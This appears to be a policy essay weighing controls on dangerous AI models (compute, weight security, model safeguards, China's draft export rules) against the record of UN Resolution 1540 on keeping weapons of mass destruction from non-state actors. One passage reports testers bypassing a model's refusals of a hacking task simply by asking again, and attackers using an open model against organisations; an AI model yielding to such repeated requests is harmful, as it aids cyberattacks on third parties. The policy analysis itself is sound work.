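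Controlling AI would be difficult, but the concentration of supply makes it more feasible. According to Transpacifica, Chinese laboratories supply nearly all of the world's up-to-date open language models. If that is right, Beijing could greatly slow the flow of new ones by itself.

In October 2026 China drafted rules that would add 23 AI technologies to its export-control list, including the weights of models above certain thresholds (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026). *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists the thresholds as two trillion parameters, 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or a place among the world's ten best models on relevant leaderboards. The commerce ministry's stated reasons included the risk that non-state actors would misuse the technology to attack critical infrastructure,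 which is close to the reasoning behind Resolution 1540.

However, the draft may do little to restrict publication. According to The Straits Times, it exempts open-source technology already in the public domain and offers streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for other exports involving open-source AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says it is unclear what counts as exporting a model, since a model is not a physical item. In the meantime, the ministry has required companies to register exports of the listed technologies, which may help it decide what counts. Beijing also has reasons to keep Chinese models open. Open models have won Chinese companies users and trust abroad, and in July President Xi urged an audience in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" to encourage open source.

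Some companies have become more cautious before the rules are final. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released the newest version of its flagship model without the weights. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but it doesn't cover open-source ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. This gap matters less while most open models come from China, but it would matter a great deal if an American company published an open model near the frontier.

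### Three controls and their gaps

Hendrycks and colleagues propose three controls, which together are the best available reply to the third view. Compute security tracks chips, information security protects weights, and AI security governs what a model will do for its users.

Compute security mainly stops a group from gathering enough chips to train its own powerful model. Besides licences and inspections, the plan includes tamper-evident cameras to confirm between visits that the chips have not moved, and satellite images to find large undeclared datacentres. Officials would also check that chips listed as obsolete were out of use, since an owner could report working chips as broken and sell them.

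Suppliers could build further limits into the chips. In one version, a chip would stop working unless it regularly received a new cryptographic signature, so a stolen one would soon become useless. In another, a chip would connect only to others on an approved list, so a smuggler with a thousand of them couldn't combine them into one large machine.

These measures do less against a group that already has the weights. At one byte per parameter, just holding a model the size of Kimi K3 in memory takes about 35 H100 chips, or around $1.1 million of hardware at the 2025 prices that Scher and colleagues gave. Few small groups could buy that much hardware discreetly, but a group could rent time on someone else's machines. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. Cloud companies would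 have to notice an attack among an enormous number of ordinary jobs.

Smaller models also catch up with the best ones, and Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on consumer graphics cards did so within a year or less. No government tracks every gaming computer, so controls on large machines can delay the use of a given ability but probably can't prevent it for long. Training thresholds also go out of date, as Scher and colleagues warned. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests adjusting the legal threshold whenever a model matches earlier performance with less computing power. That would keep the rule current but bring more and more ordinary users under it.

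The United States and its allies can do much of this without China, since they control the supply of the most advanced chips. But they can't inspect datacentres in China, and China has its own chip designs, some of which would come under export control in its October draft. Full coverage requires both governments, and their rivalry makes this the hardest control to agree on.

Information security stops thieves and insiders from copying closed models. Some of this work is routine, such as fixing known flaws in a company's computer systems. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it much harder to stop insiders, or to tighten security without slowing down researchers. Even perfect security doesn't cover models that developers choose to publish, and it can't stop an outsider from independently building an equally good model.

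Each government gains from protecting its own companies' models whether or not the other does the same. But a thief needs to copy only one sufficiently dangerous model, so overall protection is only as good as that of the most careless frontier developer. This makes information security a natural subject for a joint duty. Washington and Beijing could each require it at home without revealing to the other how their companies' defences work.

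AI security works on the commercial services that most people use, where a company can refuse dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who keep trying. This probably stops many amateurs. These safeguards do much less once a model's weights are public, when the user may have no account to close. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got round this by asking again a few times. Ding and Anderson report that the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

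Chinese developers are now trying to leave out dangerous abilities instead of training models to refuse. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the ability really is missing, a user cannot unlock it. A determined user might still train it back in, which would take some skill and data but far less computing power than building the model from scratch. It is also hard to remove only the harmful part of an ability, because people who repair software need to find flaws too.

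Any company can adopt AI security on its own, and the larger ones already do. But small actors can turn to whichever models are least secure (security arbitrage), so the effect of security on them still depends on both countries, and will depend on others as their models improve.

Publishing a model's weights completely defeats information security and mostly defeats AI security. That leaves compute security as the main protection, and it weakens as smaller models improve. For the most dangerous models, the three controls therefore depend on the publication ban that Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

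### What a delay is worth

Even successful controls may only delay when a small actor gets a given ability. That delay can be very useful if defenders take advantage of it. AISI describes the lag as a preparation period, in which people with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Anthropic, for example, has kept Mythos Preview from general release and given it to selected organisations for defensive work.

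If defenders get a new ability before attackers do, they can use the lag to repair the weaknesses it reveals, and they are exposed only for any repair time that remains after it. With a lag of six months, a browser company that needs three months to find and fix the weaknesses and update its browser is safe from that particular ability. A water company that needs two years is exposed for 18 months instead of 24. Speeding up slow repairs like these could do more good than adding a few months to the lag.

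Publishing a security fix before users receive it lets anyone study the fix to find the flaw. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Z.ai had carried out security reviews and warned affected organisations before publishing the model. Hendrycks and colleagues give Chrome as an example of software that frequent updates make more resilient, but the Firefox result suggests that even a short interval between a fix and an update can be dangerous. Developers can address this fairly easily by keeping a fix private until the update is ready.

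Defences against biological attacks take longer to build, but many would work whatever model the attacker used. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) treat such defences as a complement to technical safeguards on models. They mention screening orders for synthetic DNA, networks for detecting outbreaks early, and stockpiles of vaccines, antibiotics and equipment. For cyberattacks, they suggest dividing computer networks so that an infection can't spread, and keeping offline backups. They also cite Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unknown software flaws and reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025.

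They are cautious about how much these measures achieve. Little research exists on how well such measures work against AI-related threats, and attackers can use the same tools as defenders to find flaws. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Funding is also a worry. The UK's AI Security Institute awarded up to £4 million in total for projects to protect society's systems, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The comparison is a little unfair, since other bodies have pledged far larger sums, but it suggests that governments could secure a delay and then waste it.

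Delay also hurts defenders who can't get the best closed models. AISI notes that an organisation can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data to the developer. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its defence. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article called this overstated, because a hospital can't change its methods in a week as a ransomware gang can. Both points seem fair, and they are reasons to give hospitals and small countries supervised access to strong closed models during the delay.

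A defender that restricts its own AI capabilities may get no head start. If it limits itself to what the best AI could do a year ago, and open-weight models are six months behind the best, then anyone can download a more capable system than the defender's. The defender would need either help from people with stronger models or controls that keep small actors more than a year behind the best AI.

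## How the great powers' cooperation under Resolution 1540 has held up

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, thirteen months after the United States and Britain invaded Iraq against the opposition of France, Russia and China. The five permanent members have since quarrelled over Georgia, Syria, Crimea and the full-scale war in Ukraine. The resolution's history is therefore a fair test of whether rivals can agree to police non-state actors and continue doing so, though it concerns weapons rather than AI.

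Cooperation under Resolution 1540 involves a shared norm that no government should let terrorists have these weapons, a legal duty to act on that norm, and the daily work of the 1540 Committee and its experts. It can break down in one of these areas and survive in another. A government can believe in the norm and obey the law, for example, but still refuse to let an expert travel to a workshop.

### From Bush's speech to an agreed draft

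On 23 September 2003 President Bush asked the General Assembly for a resolution under which every country would make proliferation a crime, adopt strict export controls and secure sensitive materials. Britain had already floated a similar idea earlier that year, a counter-proliferation committee, among its European Union partners (Datan 2005, *Security Council Resolution 1540*).

Arms Control Today's *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution on Denying Terrorists WMD* reports that the United States spent nearly three months drafting the resolution, another three persuading the other permanent members, and a final month winning over the rest of the Council. Until March 2004, the talks were formally limited to the five permanent members, though others obtained copies of the drafts. Datan describes American, Russian and merged versions, with new text appearing as often as every three or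 four days.

The five permanent members argued hardest about intercepting ships. The drafts of December 2003 called on states to cooperate to prevent, "and if necessary interdict", shipments that would contribute to the spread of the weapons. The clause applied only as far as national and international law allowed, so it would not obviously have given navies new powers. The word "interdict" stayed in the January and February drafts, but the draft that the United States submitted to the full Council on 24 March instead called on states to "take cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking".

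Reports that the reference to interdiction was removed at China's request are well supported. Datan writes that China was the last of the five permanent members to agree, and did so only after the removal. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Nonproliferation Resolution Advances at UN* (2004) attributes China's resistance to doubts about the legality of intercepting ships. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Approves Resolution to Curb Spread of Illicit Arms* also reports a Chinese veto threat, which the other accounts don't mention. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, didn't answer when a reporter asked whether he had given up the reference in exchange for China's acceptance. He replied, "Well, look - any other questions?", according to the transcript that accompanies the Acronym Institute's *US introduces Draft Resolution on Non-Proliferation into the UN Security Council* (2004).

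A clause about stopping ships would have been most useful to the country with the strongest navy, so China's objection was probably about relative gains as well as law. The United States lost little when the clause was deleted. Negroponte pointed out that nothing in the draft prevented the Proliferation Security Initiative from continuing, and it did continue, outside the UN. Once the five had dropped the question of stopping other countries' ships, they could agree on what each government would do at home.

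Their draft only "calls upon" governments not to support non-State actors that seek the weapons, while the text the Council adopted makes this a binding duty. The change came in the last month, after the elected members had joined the talks. It matters for proxies because a government that arms a proxy with these weapons breaks this clause. The United States had resisted creating any committee. The March draft allowed for one that would last six months, and according to Datan, the United States accepted the final version, with a two-year mandate, only two weeks before the vote.

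Pakistan held out longest. Khan had confessed in February, and Pakistan's government feared that others would use the resolution to punish it for his network or to press it to give up its nuclear weapons. The sponsors added the word "henceforth" to the preamble so that the resolution would not apply to the past. They also changed a passage urging states to carry out non-proliferation treaties so that it covered only states that had joined them. Pakistan had not joined the nuclear treaty. Arms Control Today reports that American officials were in a hurry because Pakistan was due to take over the Council's presidency from Germany in May. Germany and others wanted the text to mention disarmament, and got a reference in the preamble.

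Council members could vote for the same text partly because they interpreted it differently, and the negotiations did not settle their disagreement over enforcement. In March, an official at the American mission said that a government that failed to comply might face the threat of sanctions or military force. After the vote, the German ambassador, Gunter Pleuger, told the Council that any such measure would need a separate decision. An American official interviewed the next day still called the resolution "the toughest mandate" the UN could give.

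### Fifteen votes and some reservations

The Council adopted the resolution on 28 April 2004 by fifteen votes to none. The UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004), the verbatim record, lists seven sponsors: France, the Philippines, Romania, Russia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Russia's representative called his country one of the initiators. China voted for the text but did not sponsor it. It stressed peaceful means and developing countries' right to use dual-use technology.

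Munir Akram, Pakistan's ambassador, said that Pakistan shared the aim of keeping the weapons from terrorists, but that the Council could not legislate for the world. Nor, he said, could it enforce the disarmament promises of five members that held both nuclear weapons and the veto. He hoped that treaties would soon cover the subject instead. He also said that Pakistan would accept no demand for access to its nuclear facilities, "much less inspections".

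Algeria's ambassador justified the vote by pointing to the lack of binding rules on non-State actors, and said the Council was acting "on an exceptional basis". He regretted that the text said too little about disarmament, did not mention zones free of weapons of mass destruction, and did not call for an early treaty on the subject. Brazil's ambassador was also deeply concerned about terrorists, but thought it inadequate to single out proliferation while the states with the weapons kept them. He saw no need to put the whole resolution under the UN Charter's enforcement provisions.

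These governments voted yes despite real objections, which is fairly good evidence that they shared the norm. It is weaker evidence of how much effort they would put into carrying out the duty. Akram, for example, told the Council that Pakistan already met most of the requirements.

In a remark that attracted less attention, the French ambassador said that the new Committee would take all its decisions unanimously, and called this the states' best guarantee that it would carry out the resolution dispassionately. Unanimity would give each of the Committee's fifteen members something close to the veto that only the five permanent members have in the Council.

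### Renewals through four crises

The Security Council renewed the Committee's mandate unanimously in 2011 and twice in 2022, and no permanent member vetoed the renewals of 2006, 2008 or 2021. The Council returned to the subject despite the war in Georgia in 2008 and the annexation of Crimea in 2014. In December 2016, with Aleppo under siege and its members bitterly divided over Syria, it adopted the resolution that followed the second comprehensive review.

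The mandate was about to run out when Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The next morning, with Russia's ambassador presiding, the Council extended it by nine months in a meeting that lasted twelve minutes, according to the United Nations record. Later that day, Russia vetoed a resolution deploring the invasion.

At the morning meeting, Russia's representative voted for the extension but complained that a purely technical one avoided the real problems with how the Committee worked. The American representative replied that the United States welcomed the extension and looked forward to a fuller resolution later in the year.

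That fuller resolution was much harder to agree on. According to Security Council Report, Mexico, which chaired the Committee, circulated a draft on 14 November 2022 and revised it three times. On 28 November it put the text under a silence procedure, under which a draft counts as agreed unless a member objects by a deadline. Russia objected to an annex on the Group of Experts' role and to a paragraph on women's participation in the Committee's activities. Mexico dropped the annex and softened the paragraph. Russia then tabled a rival draft that simply renewed the mandate, the sort of technical extension it had criticised in February. Mexico moved the passage on women to the preamble, Russia withdrew its draft, and the Council voted on 30 November, the day the mandate expired.

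Russia co-sponsored the resulting resolution, but the British and American representatives still complained that one member had prevented improvements, and the American spoke of "recalcitrance and cynicism", according to the United Nations record. On the annex, China and India shared Russia's preference for settling the experts' role inside the Committee, while Albania, France, Ireland, Mexico, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States wanted it in the resolution.

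Nobody in this dispute proposed to let the Committee lapse, and even Russia's rival draft would have kept the experts. The powers were fighting over how active the Committee should be, which gives some hope that rivals can keep a shared rule through a war. But the unanimous vote committed Russia to little, because the Committee can't investigate a government and states' duties would have continued without it. A veto would also have made Russia look indifferent to nuclear terrorism for no obvious gain.

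The comprehensive review that the Committee finished the day before the vote shows more clearly how hard it was to reach unanimity. Members negotiated over the report for more than two months, arguing about the financing of proliferation, cooperation with the Council's counter-terrorism committees, and how to refer to new and emerging technologies. Security Council Report describes the resulting recommendations as fairly general. If the powers found it hard to agree even on how to mention new technology, they would presumably struggle more to agree on a control list for AI.

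### What the Committee can still do

The United States and Russia disagree about whether every Committee member should be able to block what the experts propose to do. At consultations in May 2022, American officials argued that no other subsidiary body of the Council worked under "such self-defeating constraints". Russia wants the Committee to direct the experts strictly, and says this protects states from interference. Russia's argument has some merit, because many governments accepted the resolution in 2004 on the understanding that nobody would use it to police them, and a government that regards the experts as inspectors may stop answering their letters.

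In November 2025 the two sides repeated the argument in the Council. The United States said it was disappointed that one member's opposition had kept the experts from attending regional and subregional meetings. Security Council Report does not name that member, but it was probably Russia, given Russia's position.

In March 2026 the Committee still had no chair because the Council's members had not agreed on who would lead its subsidiary bodies that year. The United States gave the annual briefing instead, as Council president for the month. Only six of the nine expert posts were filled, and the Committee was still considering the other three. There had also been no chair to submit the annual programme of work when it was due in January. The United Kingdom, which traditionally serves as vice-chair and held the Council presidency in February, submitted it, and the Committee approved the programme,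 which runs to January 2027, without objection.

The Committee did more in the same period than these problems suggest. The March briefing reported 26 outreach events. In December 2025, officials from Latin America and the Caribbean attended a training course in Panama City for national points of contact, the region's first since 2016. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, also reports that the Committee had published its first voluntary technical reference guide, on export controls. The Council had asked the Committee to consider such a guide in 2011, more than 14 years earlier.

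Much of this work does not need a chair. In February 2026 India and the UN's disarmament office trained more than 20 officials from nine Asian and African countries at an Indian customs academy. In April more than 40 officials and other participants from nearly 20 Costa Rican ministries and institutions worked on their national plan at a workshop that Germany paid for. To close the workshop on the Committee's behalf, one of the experts read out remarks from Bahrain's ambassador, who was Council president that month.

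Helping Costa Rica write a plan threatens no great power, but reforms that need every member's agreement have fared worse. The Stimson Center (2024) reported that efforts to improve the system for matching requests for help with donors had stalled, and saw little hope even for modest changes. The daily work continues where members tolerate it or where others can do it without them, so it reaches willing countries more easily than reluctant ones. A joint policing duty on AI would have the same difficulty if its committee also required every member's agreement, because the countries where small actors find refuge are unlikely to ask for help.

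### Iran and the missing chairs

The 1540 Committee lost its chair because of a dispute over sanctions on Iran. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a "snapback" mechanism that let a participant restore UN sanctions if Iran broke its commitments. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025. Russia and China rejected the move as invalid, and the Council then could not agree on who should chair the committee overseeing the restored sanctions.

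Elected members usually chair the Council's committees, but all fifteen members have to agree on the assignments. They negotiate these as a package, so one contested post held up the rest. *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the ten elected members and the five countries due to join in 2027 jointly protested the delay. They called it the longest of its kind in the Council's history and said it had disrupted work and delayed decisions. Under the Council's working methods, members should have settled the chairs by October 2025.

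The protest did not identify who was withholding agreement. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group told Massoud that Russia, with China's implicit support, was retaliating for the restored sanctions and had shown no interest in the elected members' compromises. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, blamed Western members for refusing to reconsider sanctions he thought were no longer justified.

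The argument about relative gains does not fully explain this kind of failure, because no government seems to have thought that a chair for the 1540 Committee would help its rivals more than itself. The post was part of a package that one side could hold up. The chair of a Security Council committee on AI would be part of the same package, so a dispute over Iran or Sudan could leave the committee without a chair even while every member still feared terrorists with AI. A separate US-Chinese body would avoid that problem, though the two governments could still suspend it over Taiwan or tariffs.

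### The end of the North Korea panel

On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts that investigated breaches of the Security Council's sanctions on North Korea. The Council had set up the panel in 2009 and renewed it every year. Thirteen members voted to renew it again, and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April. Russia argued that the sanctions had lost their relevance and wanted the Council to set an end date for them. Before the veto, the panel had been examining reports that North Korean weapons were reaching Russia for use in Ukraine.

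Russia had voted for the sanctions on North Korea in a series of resolutions between 2006 and 2017, and they remained legally binding after the panel ended. But by then Russia was benefiting from its dealings with North Korea, and the panel was reporting on them. In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team outside the UN. The team can publish its findings, but without Russia and China its reports lack the authority of the panel's reports to the whole Security Council.

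The 1540 Committee's experts have kept their mandate, probably because, unlike the North Korea panel, they don't investigate anyone's shipments. This should worry supporters of joint policing, because a great power has a reason to shut down any body that can expose its proxies, as Russia did with the North Korea panel.

### US-Russian nuclear security

The United States and Russia once worked together far more closely than Resolution 1540 requires. Under the Nunn–Lugar programme and its successors, American money and specialists helped improve fences, sensors and accounting systems at Russian nuclear sites. The agreement behind the programme expired in 2013 and a narrower one replaced it. After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, both governments cut back their contacts, and that December Russian officials told the Americans that most of the joint work inside Russia would stop. Russia stayed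 away from the 2016 nuclear security summit in Washington.

Some cooperation lasted longer. The United States and Russia continued for a time to remove Soviet-supplied weapons-grade uranium from research reactors in other countries. They also kept chairing the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, a partnership of nearly 90 countries that they had founded in 2006 to run exercises and share expertise. The partnership suspended its work after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

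Rivalry was only one reason that cooperation between Russia and the United States declined. By 2014 Russia could pay for its own guards, and its officials had grown tired of being treated as recipients of aid, so some decline would probably have come anyway. But the war in Ukraine, not Russia's improved finances, stopped the joint exercises for third countries. Resolution 1540 still obliges Russia to protect its nuclear material, and Russia may well be doing so, but American specialists no longer visit the sites to check.

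Warnings between the United States and Russia about particular attacks have held up better. In December 2017 President Putin thanked President Trump by phone for intelligence that had helped stop a bombing in St Petersburg. On 7 March 2024, two years into the war in Ukraine, the American embassy in Moscow warned publicly that extremists might soon attack large gatherings, including concerts, and American officials also alerted the Russian authorities. Putin dismissed such warnings as blackmail. On 22 March gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall outside Moscow. The United States was still willing to warn Russia about terrorists, but Russia no longer trusted the warnings enough to welcome them.

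These cases are few and concern Russia more than China, but they suggest that some forms of cooperation last longer than others. Access to each other's sites ended first, then joint training, while the common legal text has so far outlasted both. Similarly, a US-Chinese agreement on what to forbid in AI might well survive a crisis that ended any visits to datacentres.

### What would show that rivalry had broken each part

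Praise for Resolution 1540 is weak evidence that the norm is holding, because governments can praise the resolution without complying with it. At the briefing in March 2026 every Council member stressed the resolution's continuing relevance, according to UNODA, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs credits it with strengthening international consensus. Governments' conduct would be better evidence. Suppose a great power knowingly let an armed group have a chemical weapon to use against its rival. If it then denied everything, the breach would be appalling, but the denial would suggest that it still expected condemnation, even from its friends. If it defended the transfer openly, or if its partners knew and did not mind, rivalry would have broken the norm. No great power is publicly known to have made such a transfer.

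The legal duty is formally very hard to remove, because repealing it would take a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. The veto that shields governments from punishment therefore also protects the rule. The more realistic danger is that a major power declares the resolution void or stops applying it to certain countries. The Iran dispute shows how this can happen, since three permanent members treat the restored sanctions as law and two do not. If a similar split developed over Resolution 1540, exporters in one bloc could ship goods that their own governments considered lawful and the other bloc considered forbidden.

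An empty post or a cancelled trip is, by itself, weak evidence that rivalry is disrupting the Committee's daily work. UN offices are short of money, and the disarmament office's newsletter describes competition for donors as increasingly tough. Rivalry is the better explanation when the money and a candidate are available and one power still refuses. The United States alleged roughly this about the experts' travel in November 2025. If such refusals continued for several years, or if the Committee could not adopt a programme of work at all, it would exist only on paper.

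The next comprehensive review, due before December 2027, will be a useful test of this cooperation. The Committee agreed in December 2025 on how to conduct it and has begun updating the national matrices, for which it asked governments to send new information by the end of May 2026. In 2022 the expiry of the mandate forced Russia and the Western members to settle within hours. Nothing expires in 2027, so either side can hold out without putting the Committee at risk. If they still produce a report, and it is specific about the experts or new technology, that will be better evidence of cooperation than another unanimous renewal.

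## Whether Resolution 1540 has kept weapons from non-State actors

The great powers have kept Resolution 1540 in force, but this affects terrorists and smugglers only if it changes what they can buy, make or move. Its effects could appear in the laws governments pass, the controls officials enforce, and the attacks or purchases that fail or never begin. The evidence is fairly good on laws, thin on enforcement and almost non-existent on prevention, which is the resolution's purpose.

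### Laws on paper

By October 2025, 185 UN members had sent the 1540 Committee at least a first report and eight had not (1540 Committee, 2025). The Committee had written to those eight again in September. The total reached 185 in March 2022 with Mozambique's first report, according to the UN Security Council, and was still 185 four years later (Security Council Report, 2026).

A first report doesn't commit a government to much, since it can describe steps the government only intends to take. Shirazyan, in *Building a Universal Counter-Proliferation Regime*, gives a more substantial figure of more than 145 reported measures per country on average. But these include laws that already existed, so a country could report many measures without passing any because of the resolution.

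The broadest figure comes from the Committee's 2022 review, which put global implementation at 56%, up about 6% since 2016. According to the Stimson Center, this is the share of fields filled in across all countries' matrices. If the rise means six percentage points, governments were filling about one field in a hundred each year and would need another 44 years at that rate to fill the rest. A score of 100% may not be a sensible goal, though, since an island state with no nuclear material has little use for detailed rules on accounting for it.

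The average also combines nuclear, chemical and biological measures, which probably hides large differences between them. Treaties with inspectors cover chemical and nuclear items. Biology has no comparable system, and hardly any country oversees dual-use research, according to an estimate that Emery-Xu and colleagues quote.

One law can also count several times, because the matrices break each national report into separate indicators, as the Nautilus Institute's *The UN Security Council Resolution 1540* explains. For example, an act that bans making, possessing and transferring chemical weapons can fill three fields.

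Officials in a foreign ministry may write the national report without knowing what happens at the border. In the year to October 2025 the Committee and its experts visited four countries, all by invitation, to help with voluntary action plans. These visits are useful, but they are a poor way to find out whether customs officers inspect cargo.

### From the statute book to the port

At a forum in Manila in March 2026, according to UNODA, officials who work on trade controls repeatedly said that they could no longer judge how effective a country's system was from its licensing procedures and control lists alone. They also wanted to consider how early a system detects risks and how well its internal checks work.

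In 2007, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, invented a company and applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a licence to buy radioactive sources. The commission issued a genuine licence within 28 days without anyone visiting the company's premises. The investigators then altered copies of it to remove the limit on how much they could buy. Such sources could be used in a dirty bomb, which Resolution 1540 does not clearly cover, but a false company could get a pump or a toxic chemical in the same way. The United States would still have correctly received an X in the matrix, because it had a licensing law.

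The 1540 Committee runs no tests of this kind, so most of the evidence on enforcement comes from officials' own accounts. 1540 Compass (2024), a journal about carrying out the resolution, describes earnest and often motivated officials who lacked the budget to develop or enforce export controls, border security and safeguards on dangerous materials. This account comes from people who work with such officials, so it may be too favorable.

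A 2020 survey supports the same conclusion. It went to the national points of contact, the officials who deal with the Committee, in 105 countries. According to the Stimson Center, many of those who replied had difficulty with reporting and were unclear about their own role. But only 34 replied, and the other 71 may well include the countries with the fewest staff. By March 2026, 157 countries had named a point of contact.

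The Committee received five requests for help in the year to October 2025, although 46 countries and 20 organisations had offered assistance. One would expect more requests if the problem is a lack of money and staff. The Stimson Center reports that governments find it difficult to get technical help through the Committee, so they may be asking donors directly. The Committee changed its system in November 2024 to make it faster, and the low number of requests since then suggests that slowness was not the only deterrent.

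Existing laws, even when enforced well, can miss people who help smugglers. The Stimson Center cites a 2021 commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, on how North Korea exploits gaps in the rules for lawyers, accountants and other professionals who assist with the trade and financing of dual-use goods. A broker working for terrorists could exploit the same gaps.

### Capacity or willingness

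Researchers offer two main explanations for why states break treaties. Under the managerial theory, governments fall short because the rules are unclear, they lack the means, or new laws take time. Under the enforcement theory, they weigh the advantages and disadvantages, and comply when it suits them or when someone puts pressure on them. The remedy depends on the cause, because threatening a government that has nobody to draft the law does little, as does training officials whose government doesn't want to act.

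*Has UN Security Council Resolution 1540 Strengthened the International Nonproliferation Regime?* (2019), a doctoral dissertation, tested both theories using a database of the measures recorded for every UN member between 2006 and 2015. It used regressions to estimate how implementation varied with countries' characteristics, across countries and over time. Economic capacity, foreign aid and the activity of non-governmental organisations were all associated with higher implementation, which fits the managerial theory. So were security interests and political will, which fit the enforcement theory. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, also tended to have higher implementation after controlling for other factors. This is a little surprising, because many developing countries had objected to the Council acting as a legislator.

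These are correlations, and in some the causation could run in either direction. Foreign aid may help a country pass export controls, or donors may favour countries that are already passing them.

Conroy (2017), in *Nonproliferation Regime Compliance*, started from the idea that governments which respect the rule of law at home will also comply with international rules. His statistical analysis found that the rule of law and the compliance of a country's neighbours both strongly predicted how fully it carried out Resolution 1540. The rule-of-law result may depend on the measure used, because the link disappears with a measure based on how much of a country's money is in banks instead of cash.

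Conroy then examined three countries, and none fit his theory. He expected low to medium scores for Argentina and South Africa, but both scored well above their regions. Malaysia scored low, although he expected a high score. He concluded that the rule of law probably matters less in individual cases, and that regional compliance is the better guide. Argentina and South Africa had given up nuclear programmes, South Africa after building six bombs. They may therefore have had unusually knowledgeable officials and a stronger wish to look reliable, neither of which a rule-of-law index would measure.

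Malaysia is the most instructive of the three because it had clear warning. A factory near Kuala Lumpur had made centrifuge parts for Libya through Khan's network, which became public in early 2004, but Malaysia adopted comprehensive export controls only in 2010. It had a working civil service throughout, so lack of capacity does not explain the six-year delay well. Its government saw little security benefit in the controls and feared that they would hurt trade. It seems to have changed course mainly because a new prime minister wanted better relations with the United States, which could offer political and economic benefits.

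Both explanations therefore hold, but for different countries. Lack of capacity probably accounts for most of the gaps in small and poor states, where a few officials have to handle overlapping treaties, UN resolutions and export rules. In trading countries with the means to act, willingness seems to matter more. Shirazyan, who conducted 52 interviews, adds that the 1540 Committee has performed weakly and that its early efforts to win acceptance have limited its ability to manage the resolution's implementation. Meier, in *Non-integrative arms control*, likewise blames weak compliance and a lack of institutional support.

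Conroy and the 2019 dissertation both mainly measured whether governments had adopted the required measures, and Conroy defines success as the passage of domestic laws. Their results are therefore much better evidence of which countries pass laws than of which enforce them. A country that lacks the capacity to write a law presumably has even less capacity to police its ports.

### Why the absence of a nuclear attack proves little

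No terrorist group has ever exploded a nuclear weapon, either before or after the resolution was adopted in 2004. Attacks with chemical and biological weapons were already rare before then. The best-known cases from the preceding decade are Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attacks in 1994 and 1995 and the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States.

The absence of a terrorist nuclear attack since 2004 is only weak evidence that the resolution works. Suppose that without it terrorists would carry out one nuclear attack every 50 years on average, at random intervals. The chance of no attack in 22 years would be e^(−22/50), or about 64%. If the resolution halved the risk, the chance would be e^(−22/100), or about 80%. Someone who thought both possibilities equally likely in 2004 should now put the chance that the resolution halved the risk at about 55%. It would take about 230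 years without an attack for a halved risk to become ten times as likely as no effect. The numbers are invented, but any plausible figure for so rare an event leads to much the same conclusion.

The absence of attacks also has other explanations. Weapons-grade uranium and plutonium are hard to make or steal. Governments had been removing such material from vulnerable sites since the 1990s, and after 2001 they put far more money and people into intelligence and military action against terrorist groups. The Nunn–Lugar programme, the Proliferation Security Initiative and the nuclear security summits of 2010 to 2016 all overlapped with the resolution. If an attack did fail for lack of uranium, any of several of these efforts could have been the reason.

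The 2019 dissertation reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that the world is safer than in 2004. It found that the countries that matter most for proliferation, such as trans-shipment hubs and those with large stocks of dangerous materials, had carried out a higher share of the duties relevant to them than UN members had on average. That is encouraging, since a law in a major port matters more than one in a country no cargo passes through. But the comparison still measures only recorded laws and controls, and countries with dangerous industries had reasons to regulate them long before the Council told them to.

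### The Islamic State's chemical weapons

Resolution 1540 had bound every state for a decade when the Islamic State captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014. The group used the laboratories of the city's university to develop chemical weapons. It made sulphur mustard, a blistering agent, and also attacked with chlorine, a common water disinfectant. A joint investigation by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons found that the group had used mustard in the Syrian town of Marea in August 2015. In March 2016 it fired mustard at the Iraqi town of Taza Khurmatu and injured hundreds of people.

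The duties in the resolution would probably not have prevented this. No government is known to have supplied the programme, so the ban on state support made no difference. Laws against making the weapons could not be enforced in Mosul once the police had fled. Under the duty to secure materials, Iraq could in principle have moved the most dangerous chemicals out of the city beforehand. But chlorine is too common to be on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists, so it probably doesn't count as "related material" unless a country has listed it. The group also controlled a large sulphur mine and processing plant south of the city, and sulphur is used to make mustard gas.

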